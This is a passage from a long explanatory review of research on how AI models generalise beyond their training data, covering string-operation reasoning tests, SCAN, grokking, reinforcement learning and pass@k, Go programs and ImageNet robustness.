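Zhao and colleagues also further trained two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on two-step DataAlchemy problems. Both then solved every two-step problem but no one-step problems. On three-step problems, LLaMA3-8B scored 0% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.26%. To test format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the questions. At a noise level of 5%, accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10% for Qwen3-14B. Deleting a letter also shortens the string, so the format test partly repeats the length test.

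When the models made mistakes, they tended to repeat what they had done in training. One model had trained only on a rotation followed by a shift. Asked to rotate HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC for the first step but then shifted that to HFCU instead of rotating it back to HUSP. A model that had trained on four letters answered a five-letter question with four letters. When the test swapped the order of a rotation and a shift, the model still did them in the order used in training. Its steps were always wrong, but its answers were always right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

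A little extra training fixed some of this. The models quickly learned unseen operations once the researchers added about 0.015% of the held-back data. If that is a percentage of all 456,976 four-letter strings, it comes to about 70 examples.

### Is the reasoning a mirage?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, but some of their tests cannot support this. A model that has never seen an example of a shift cannot have learned what the symbol for it means, and a person without examples could not work it out either. Two of the zeros in the table come from such tests, so they are not evidence about reasoning.

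The new pair of familiar operations is a fairer test, but the training data did not settle which rule the models should learn. In one version, the models trained on rotation–rotation, rotation–shift and shift–rotation, and were tested on shift–shift. Whenever the first operation in training was a shift, the second was a rotation. The rules "after a shift, rotate" and "follow the list" therefore both fit every training example, as in the problem of the lamp with three switches. Following the list seems obvious to people because they have seen thousands of other lists, but these models had seen only this one kind.

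Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern for models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, all trained from scratch on the same narrow data. The largest had almost 50,000 times as many weights as the smallest but was no better at following a list in a new order. This weakens the software engineer Goedecke's objection, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to show anything about reasoning models. Two larger existing models did little better after further training. On new pairs of operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the data grows and becomes more varied along with the model, which is how companies scale. The further training was also heavy (24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples), and it may have overwritten a general tendency to follow instructions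 that the two existing models already had.

Goedecke also points out that the DataAlchemy task is computation with a fixed procedure. Real reasoning models change approach when one isn't working, which the task never requires. He adds that the paper doesn't compare the models with people, who also do badly outside their own fields. Both points count against the word "mirage", but neither accounts for the model's failure to carry out two familiar operations in a row.

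If as few as 70 examples were enough, the models probably learned something about the operation itself and not just a list of answers. But this did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of string. When Zhao and colleagues tested strings that put the training letters in a new order, or that used letters missing from the training strings, exact matches fell from 100% to 0%. Extra training helped with new orders only if its examples closely resembled the test strings. In DataAlchemy, then, models hardly generalised beyond the kinds of string, and the orders and numbers of operations, in their training data.

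### New combinations of known words

Earlier work on new combinations relied heavily on SCAN, a collection of simple commands and matching actions that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. For example, the command "jump twice and run" should produce JUMP JUMP RUN. Researchers split the commands into training and test sets in several ways, and accuracy depends greatly on which split they use.

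| Division | What is new in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Commands of familiar kinds | 100% |
| Jump | "Jump" inside longer commands, after training on "jump" only by itself | 12.5% |
| Around right | "Around right", after training on "around left" and "opposite right" | 2.5% |
| Length | Longer sequences of actions | 14% or 0% |

The first three figures come from *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) and are for recurrent networks, which read a command word by word. On the length test, *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) reports about 14% for a recurrent network and 0% for two transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The networks did much better when researchers held back "turn left" instead of "jump". Turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left", so the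 networks had already seen it in combination.

In 2019 Lake found a way to train a network for the jump test. He shuffled the meanings of the verbs in each round of training, so that "jump" might mean RUN in one round and LOOK in the next. The network's input included a few examples of the current meanings. Memorising what "jump" meant no longer helped, so the network had to read the meaning from the examples and apply it to the command. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) gives its scores as 99.95% on the jump test and 98.71% on "around right", but only 16.64% on length. In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a broader version in *Nature*, which scored more than 99% on the jump and "around right" tests but still failed on longer outputs.

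So an ordinary network can learn to combine words systematically, but people supplied much of the solution. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) points out that this sort of training needs extra data from grammars already known to be close to the test grammar. The original data fitted the intended rule and a rule that treated "jump" as a special case equally well, but after Lake's shuffling only the intended rule worked.

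Many models with high scores on the jump test did poorly on harder tests. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) describes harder ways to split SCAN into training and test data, designed to make the combinations in the two sets as different as possible. Most models that were nearly perfect on "jump" scored under 10% on these splits. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues reversed the task, so that models had to produce a command from the actions, and success on SCAN did not reliably carry over. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) criticises the 2023 method because its models still make errors that follow no rule.

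The system in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* did solve the length test. Its network infers an explicit grammar from examples, and that grammar translates the commands. A rule for "twice" works the same way in long and short commands, so length is no longer a difficulty once the network has found the rule.

### Longer inputs

Transformers have trouble with inputs longer than those they were trained on. They process the tokens of an input side by side, so developers have to mark each token's place with a position encoding, a set of numbers that stands for "first", "second" and so on. In many designs the model learns these numbers in training. If no training example has more than 20 tokens, training never adjusts the numbers for position 21. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) gives this as the reason another type of network, the CNN, scored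 near 0% on SCAN's length test.

To add 482 and 317 in columns, a model has to match the units digits, 2 and 7, which are the third and seventh symbols in "482+317". A model that has learned to match the third symbol with the seventh adds three-digit numbers correctly but fails on longer ones. In a sum of two twelve-digit numbers, for example, the units digits are the 12th and 25th symbols.

Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave digits in the same column the same position number, so that units matched units at any length. They started the numbering at a random point in each training example so that the high position numbers got some training too. A single-layer transformer trained on sums of up to 30 digits could then add numbers of up to 200 digits. The model also wrote its answers backwards, units first, so each digit depended only on its own column and the last carry.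 Written forwards, the first digit of the answer to 999,999 + 1 depends on a carry through every column. The gain in length came from people who knew how column addition works and built its alignment into the inputs, and it required no extra data or weights.

The format of the written steps can also determine the result. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, taught Qwen3-4B five operations on strings of Greek letters, including reversing, rotating and removing duplicates. Each training set contained roughly 5,000 steps. The table shows the accuracy on chains of different lengths.

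| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations, steps written out | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Three-step chains, steps written out | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three-step chains, answer only | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

In further tests, one operation appeared in training only by itself, never in a chain, much like "jump" in SCAN. The models still solved 67% to 87% of nine-step chains, depending on the operation.

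Liang and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If a model writes out its steps and each step resembles steps from training, its error on the whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of its errors on the single steps. The constant doesn't depend on the chain's length. A nine-step problem can therefore be new as a whole while every step in it is familiar. In practice, the steps became less familiar as chains grew. A nine-step chain is as long as three three-step chains, so at the three-step success rate of 99.3%, the model should have solved 98% of nine-step chains, but it solved 79%.

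The theorem also requires each written step to contain everything the next one needs. In the standard format, the model wrote the current string and the remaining operations at every step. When the researchers left this record out, average accuracy fell from 97% to 96% on three-step chains and from 85% to 68% on seven-step chains.

The most likely reason this worked when DataAlchemy failed is that the training chains were more varied. Five operations make 125 different three-step chains, and with that many, a model does better to learn to read the list than to learn each chain. DataAlchemy's models had trained on one to three chains. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by adding operations to DataAlchemy one at a time. The format is probably not the reason, because DataAlchemy's examples also showed the current string and the remaining operation. Qwen3-4B's exposure to ordinary text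 doesn't explain the difference either, because Qwen3-14B had also seen a great deal of it.

### Grokking

In all these experiments, researchers inferred what a model had learned from its answers. In one well-known case, they also found the rule in the model's weights. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock face. One model, trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps but failed on the other half. It got those right only after close to a million steps. The researchers called this delayed success grokking.

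Neel Nanda and colleagues took such a model apart in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It added numbers modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 after 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the model trained on 30% of them. Its procedure resembles turning the hand of a clock:

1. The model converts each number into an angle, stored as a sine and a cosine. On an ordinary clock 9 would be 270° and 5 would be 150°.
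2. It combines these by the school formula cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, and the matching formula for the sine. This gives the total angle. On the clock that is 420°, the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the total. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the gap is zero.

On a single circle with 113 positions, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, which makes them hard to tell apart. The model therefore ran the calculation on five circles at once, each with a different frequency, so that adding 1 moves the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. Nanda's team checked this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Accuracy fell when they removed any of the five circles, but not when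 they removed other frequencies.

They could also watch the rule develop. The model memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, the circular procedure grew inside the network while the test results were still poor. Over the next few thousand passes, the memorised answers faded and test accuracy rose sharply. The training procedure penalised large weights, and the general rule needs less weight than memorised answers do, so training kept favouring the rule even after the model got every training example right.

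This is about the strongest evidence there is for rule learning. Nobody programmed the trigonometry into the model, and it correctly answered thousands of sums that were not in its training data. But the test sums were a random sample from the same table as the training sums. Each number from 0 to 112 appeared in about 34 training examples as the first number and about 34 as the second. The test sums were new instances, the mildest kind of novelty, so the model generalised without extrapolating. It could not be given the sum 113 + 5, because it had no symbol for 113.

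Models can also learn a rule before they memorise. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on an invented language with six kinds of word, ten words of each kind, and a fixed order apart from one kind that could come first or last. A model that knows this grammar perfectly, but not which sentences it has seen, needs 20.93 bits to encode a sentence (one for the choice of order and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 for each of the six words). If it needs fewer bits for a training sentence, it must have memorised that sentence. Early in training, training and held-back sentences approached 20.93 bits together, so the models were learning the grammar. The smallest model stayed near that value. The larger ones went on to memorise, and their predictions for held-back sentences got worse the longer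 they trained on the same examples. In Nanda's experiment, by contrast, additional computing power on the same examples led the model to replace memorised answers with a rule.

### Varied data as distinct from more data

Larger collections of real text are usually also more varied, so it is hard to tell whether size or variety helps. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, separated the two. They made up 100 "facts", each a pair of symbols that belong together, and 10 templates, which are patterns of background symbols with two gaps for a fact. Every model trained for the same number of steps, and the only difference was how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine. The test placed facts in templates where they had never appeared.

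All the models eventually became perfect on familiar pairings. On unfamiliar ones, models that had seen each fact in very few templates often failed, and for some kinds of template no amount of further training helped. Variety also slowed learning at the start, so a middling amount was best for short training runs and high variety was best only for longer ones. The researchers then took a model trained on varied data and transplanted its layers that translate symbols into numbers and back. With those layers in place, the rest of the network could learn the general solution even from the narrow data, which shows that the network had been capable of that solution but training on narrow data had not led to it.

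Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, got a similar result with text closer to real language. They added invented groups to a collection of children's stories and trained a model with 68 million weights on it. Repeating a bare statement, such as "pezzdens are fast", made the model worse at adjusting when the context called for it, as when an aeroplane has a broken engine. A mixture of plain statements, individual examples, exceptions and explanations worked better. In existing models with public training data, greater size didn't fix the problem and in one respect made it worse. The smallest model, with 14 million weights, rated a feature as more likely in a context that favours it 82% of the time. The largest did so about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers suspect that larger models memorise the stock phrase more strongly.

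Variety helps only if a model can connect the different versions. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. They added made-up facts to one copy or the other and measured how much seeing a fact in one copy helped a model answer questions about it in the other. A score of 100% would mean that it helped as much as seeing the fact in the same copy. The score was −2.6% for a model with 360 million weights and −1.5% for one with 7 billion, so essentially no knowledge transferred. When they forced half of each token's internal representation to be the same in both copies, the score rose to 83%.

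Real pairs of languages did little better in pretraining. English and Arabic scored 0.9% in the smaller model. This limits the benefit of adding languages to a training set, as Alibaba did for Qwen3. A model may learn to write a new language well and still not know, in that language, a fact its training data gave only in English. The experiment covered only pretraining, so later training stages may help.

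### From small models to large ones

A success in a small model carries over to large models more easily than a failure does. Large language models learn in the same basic way, so the clock procedure refutes the claim that such training can only store and retrieve examples. It doesn't show that a large model uses a rule for any given task. Nanda's team could check for a rule because their model had one layer and was trained on one task. Researchers are nowhere near having such a complete account of a chatbot. Small experiments on reinforcement learning, or on how the variety of training tasks affects in-context learning, have the same strength and limit.

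Small models' failures carry over less well to large models, because so many of them came from training data that fit more than one rule. A large collection of text contains recipes, computer programs and assembly instructions in many orders and lengths, which may teach a model to follow lists in general. The failures still help predict a large model's weak points, which are likely to involve things that always occur together in its training data, unusually long inputs, and facts that appear there in only one form.

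The SCAN results show how hard it is to check whether a large model has gone beyond its training data. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3, 14 examples of splitting a command into simpler ones and solving those in turn. The model then got at least 99% of SCAN's length test right, compared with 16% when the examples showed ordinary chain-of-thought steps. Small transformers had failed this test, and the result again depended on how the steps were written out. But SCAN had been on the internet for four years by then, and outsiders could not tell whether it was in the model's training data.

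## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects existing ones

AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games, so contamination is not a concern. Its neural network took a board position and gave a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before every move, the program used the network to explore 1,600 lines of play, and this search usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimate towards the result of the game. Each improvement in the network improved the next search, and DeepMind ran this loop for 4.9 million games. The program rediscovered corner openings that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some for variations nobody had known.

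AlphaZero, its successor, applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, it won 155 games and lost 6. Like Deep Blue, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that people had designed, and it examined about 60 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 a second, so it relied far more on what it had learned about which moves were worth exploring.

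Such programs go beyond human play, but they can still fail in positions that rarely come up in their own games. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a Go program of the same general type. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it didn't play Go well in general. It got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo didn't defend in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Such rings seldom arise between good players, so self-play had probably given KataGo little practice with them.

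KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers, and using a different network architecture. Some of the defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three most of the time, usually with another version of the ring. The extra training covered particular rings and apparently did not teach KataGo a general rule about them.

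### Learning from checked answers

Language models can't start from random play. Every game of Go has a winner, so even a beginner gets feedback, and a program that plays itself always meets an opponent of its own strength. A model that writes tokens at random will practically never produce a correct proof. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model and give it problems whose answers a computer program can check. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is behind most reasoning models. A common version works as follows:

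1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say eight.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one or, if the task is to write code, runs the code on a set of tests. A correct solution earns 1 and any other earns 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
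4. The training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in solutions with positive scores more likely and those in solutions with negative scores less likely.

People supply the problems and answers but don't have to write the steps in between. The checker tests only the answers, so training can reinforce behaviour that nobody wanted.

If all eight solutions fail, or all succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), training on school-level word problems raised a model's test score from 35.3% to 47.3% in 140 steps. About 30% of its early practice attempts succeeded. Another run used harder problems but started from a better model, which already got 77% of its practice attempts right. That model's score did not improve. At the other extreme, a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts would produce a correct solution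 in about one of every 125,000 groups of eight.

### Counting attempts

Researchers measure rare successes with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 7.6%, so pass@256 is about 92%. Averaged over a test, pass@k is the expected share of problems the model solves within *k* attempts.

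Which of two models scores higher can depend on *k*, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a steady model always solves the same 40 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, while an erratic model can solve 70 of the 100 but succeeds on each only one time in ten. With one attempt per problem, the steady model scores 40% and the erratic one 7%. With 256 attempts, the steady model still scores 40%, but the erratic one reaches 70%.

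### What base models can already do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning makes models steadier in roughly this way. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics problems, using base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and on code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models generally caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model at successive points in its reinforcement learning on competition mathematics.

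| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the early improvement carried over to new problems. But after step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the practice problems but only 3 points on the new ones, and pass@256 fell on both.

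The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model could solve all but one of them.

Some of the base model's successes could be lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue's team read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On AIME, leaving out one unclear case, they found sound reasoning for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. This check was not strict enough. One base-model solution that the paper prints as correct uses the right method but adds 195, 367,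 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel. But guesswork can't explain the similar results on code, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can find. Nearly every solution the model tries during this training resembles something it was already likely to write, and most attempts that stray far from that are nonsense and receive no reward. The researchers contrast this with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were allowed, because the stronger model supplied solutions that the base model would rarely have produced.

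Later comparisons also find few problems that only the trained model can solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. It took the share of problems that only the trained model solved in eight attempts and subtracted the share that only the starting model solved. The difference was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of problems. A problem could count as newly solved even if the starting model could sometimes solve it, because a model with a 5% success rate fails all eight attempts about two times in three. The trained models improved mainly by finishing more answers within the length limit and getting a larger share of those answers right.

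*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, found a slightly larger gain. The base model and the trained model both fulfilled 362 of 398 requests within 128 attempts. The trained model alone fulfilled another 20, and the base model alone fulfilled 3 to 5, depending on how the judges settled disputed images. Given 1,024 attempts, the base model fulfilled 10 of those 20. Most of the other 10 were for objects in unusual colours and a particular arrangement, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

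### Longer training and more varied attempts

Several teams have found wider gains by changing the training. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some tasks that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, pass@128 fell, as Yue's team would have predicted.

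In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model write 64 solutions to each practice problem. Pass@k then rose over a wide range of *k*. They attribute the difference from Yue's result to the larger number of solutions per problem and to a different starting model, which had already received some training after pretraining. Yue's team had tried 32 solutions per problem instead of 8, which helped only a little.

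Wu's team also found a way to train the model on problems it seldom or never solved. They showed it part of a human solution as a hint, had it write its own solution from the beginning, and trained it on the correct ones before starting reinforcement learning. This raised the final scores. Training directly on the human solutions worked much worse, perhaps because they were too unlike anything the model would write. The hints expanded what the model could do, but part of the new knowledge came from people.

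The fall in pass@k at high *k* also depends on what the training rewards. If the checker is the only source of reward, a model that has one working method gets no extra reward for finding another. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) gave extra reward to solutions whose internal representations differed from those of the others in the group. This kept pass@k at high *k* from falling below the base model's. On AIME 2024, their model solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as a conventionally trained one did with 256.

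### A test with known pretraining

None of these teams knew exactly what their models had seen in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the pretraining data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on invented arithmetic problems, set in places such as a zoo or a school. Pretraining included problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

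Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on ones with 15 to 20. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the practice problems had 17 to 20 operations, which the base model hardly ever solved. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning adds abilities only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do. Self-play provides such practice automatically, because the opponent improves along with the player.

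The gain on 15 to 20 operations is good evidence of extrapolation. The base model's accuracy there was close to zero, and the models that improved had seen no problems that long in pretraining or in practice. But they had learned the individual operations in pretraining. In further experiments, reinforcement learning could not carry the model's skills over to a given setting if problems in that setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%. A share of 1% was enough, even though those problems had just two operations and the test problems had up to 20.

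This partly reconciles the earlier results, since pretraining data probably covers ordinary mathematics and code well, but it doesn't explain all of Yue's findings. The small models already solved nearly all the familiar problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to rise. Yue's base model had more room to improve, because it left 31% of the new competition problems unsolved after 256 attempts, yet reinforcement learning didn't reduce that share. Those problems may have been too far beyond the model's existing abilities, but nobody can check this without knowing what Qwen2.5 was trained on.

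### The base-model barrier

Theory gives a reason why distance from the base model matters so much. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied simplified models in which training adjusts only the last layer. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of checked attempts needed to make it reliable grows roughly as 1/α. If it does no better than chance, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. With ten options for each token, a random 20-token answer is right on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a checker judged each token as it came, about 200 guesses would be enough, ten per token. In this theory, rewarding correct steps can therefore avoid the exponential growth.

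In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried this on one AIME problem with three versions of a 7-billion-weight model. A second language model gave partial credit for reaching any of five key steps in a known solution.

| Version of the model | Success rate before | After rewards for the answer only | After rewards for steps |
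|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the solution beforehand | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay's team argue that sufficiently detailed rewards can teach behaviour that the base model practically never shows. The rise in success rate from 3.9% to 92.2% is a weak test of this claim, because a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. When the model started with a 0% success rate, neither kind of reward produced a correct answer, although the model did learn to complete some of the steps. The step rewards also contained information about the solution that somebody already had to know.

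*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides better evidence. It used invented families of coding problems, including some that the model had not solved in any attempt before training. According to a summary of the result in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026), models could still learn such problems if the reward gave partial credit instead of only pass or fail.

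Chen and colleagues also found that training does not always improve a model on problems it occasionally solves. They looked at practice problems that three small models at first solved less than 10% of the time. The models never improved meaningfully on 17% to 30% of these, even though they sometimes solved them during training. Replaying correct solutions or sampling more of them did not fix this. The models often reached the right answers to these problems through incoherent or mistaken steps. The weight changes that would make such solutions more likely also had little in common with those that helped on other problems. So pass@k can overstate a base model's abilities, because some of its rare successes don't use a method that training could strengthen.

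### A few decisions in each answer

If reinforcement learning selects among abilities a model already has, it may do so by changing only a small fraction of the tokens in an answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems with a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

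The trained model tended to begin its answers with the word "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way produced 35% of the gain from training. The base model evidently had some problem-solving ability that its usual openings didn't bring out.

But 4% of tokens is still a lot of help. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model made about 250 choices in each, and every choice affected what the base model wrote next. A sampling method that favoured answers to which the base model already gave high probability did not consistently improve results on AIME. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices either. The trained model had learned which choice to make at which point, and these methods could not extract that information from the base model's own probabilities.

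Combining steps can also be a separate skill. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on operations such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. Practice on single operations often improved performance on those operations but did not reliably help with sequences of them, while practice on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to merge later. On these tasks, models that had practised single operations remained nearly perfect on each one, but their performance on the combined task soon fell to almost zero as the task got longer.

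He's team also compared reinforcement learning with training on worked solutions. Both did well on sequences like those in training, but reinforcement learning did better on larger problems. They cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught models to nest string operations inside one another.

### From near zero to near one

Much of the dispute is about whether a model that solves a problem once in several hundred attempts already has the ability to solve it. Yue's team point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would include a correct solution. Researchers therefore have to choose a limit on attempts before they can say an ability is "already there". With a limit of 256, a problem with a 0.27% success rate has an even chance of counting as solvable, though that rate has no special significance.

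A system that rarely succeeds is useful only if there is a way to identify its correct answers. If a program can test every answer, as in some searches for new mathematical results, a success rate of 1% may be enough. Someone who asks a medical question can't pick out the one correct answer in a hundred, so for that person a rise from 1% to 99% makes a useless system useful.

A model's reliability on single steps also determines which long tasks it can complete. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time, independently, completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it completes all ten about 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore make a long task possible in practice, even if the model has never seen that combination of steps. This can reasonably be called a new ability, though it differs from inventing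 a step that the base model could not produce at all.

The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mostly adds abilities. It has most clearly extended the base model's abilities to longer problems built from known operations and to tasks where the reward gave credit for partial progress. Self-play shows that the method can go much further, since AlphaGo Zero had no human games to select from. Most of the language-model experiments used small or medium-sized models and short training runs compared with those at the leading companies, so they don't show the limit for the largest systems. The experiments also all relied on a checker that could judge attempts no person had made. A model that learns only from photographs or weather records gets no feedback on cases missing from that data.

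## Image recognition and weather forecasting outside the recorded data

Photographs and weather records suit tests of extrapolation because researchers often know which pictures or years a model trained on. They can also check its output against independent facts, such as what a picture shows or how hot it got in London.

### A second ImageNet test

For years, researchers measured progress in image recognition by the share of ImageNet's test photographs that a model sorted correctly into 1,000 categories. Because they kept using the same test, they may have gradually fitted their models to its quirks. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, from about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels in much the same way.

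Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which Recht's team equated with about five years of progress in the field. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If developers had only been fitting their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only photographs that nearly all the workers had labelled the same way, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test.

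In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical mistake. Recht's team had matched the two tests by the share of workers who recognised the object in each picture, but with only a few votes per picture, some of the new pictures passed by luck and were harder than they seemed. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. So the models handled new pictures fairly well, and their scores fell more because of a small, unintended change in how people chose the pictures than because the pictures were new.

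### Effective robustness

Some later tests changed the pictures on purpose, for example by replacing photographs with sketches. Models that do better on the ordinary test usually do better on these tests too, so a high score on sketches doesn't show that a model is unusually good at coping with change. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020) therefore defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the changed test minus the accuracy expected from its score on the ordinary test. If models that score 76% on ImageNet typically score 25% on sketches, a model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 60% on sketches has an effective robustness of 35 points.

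"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) compared 204 image-recognition models on photos that differed naturally from those in the standard test. Most models did almost no better on these photos than their standard test scores predicted. Techniques that protected models against artificial changes, such as added noise, rarely helped with natural ones. Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the main exception. It helped in several cases, but most of the gap between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy on the new photos remained.

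OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, did far better. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million pictures from the web with their accompanying text. To sort pictures into categories, a user writes a description of each category, such as "a photo of a tractor", and CLIP picks the best match, so it needed no further training on ImageNet's labelled examples. OpenAI compared it with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet in the usual way.

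| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Recht's new photographs | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

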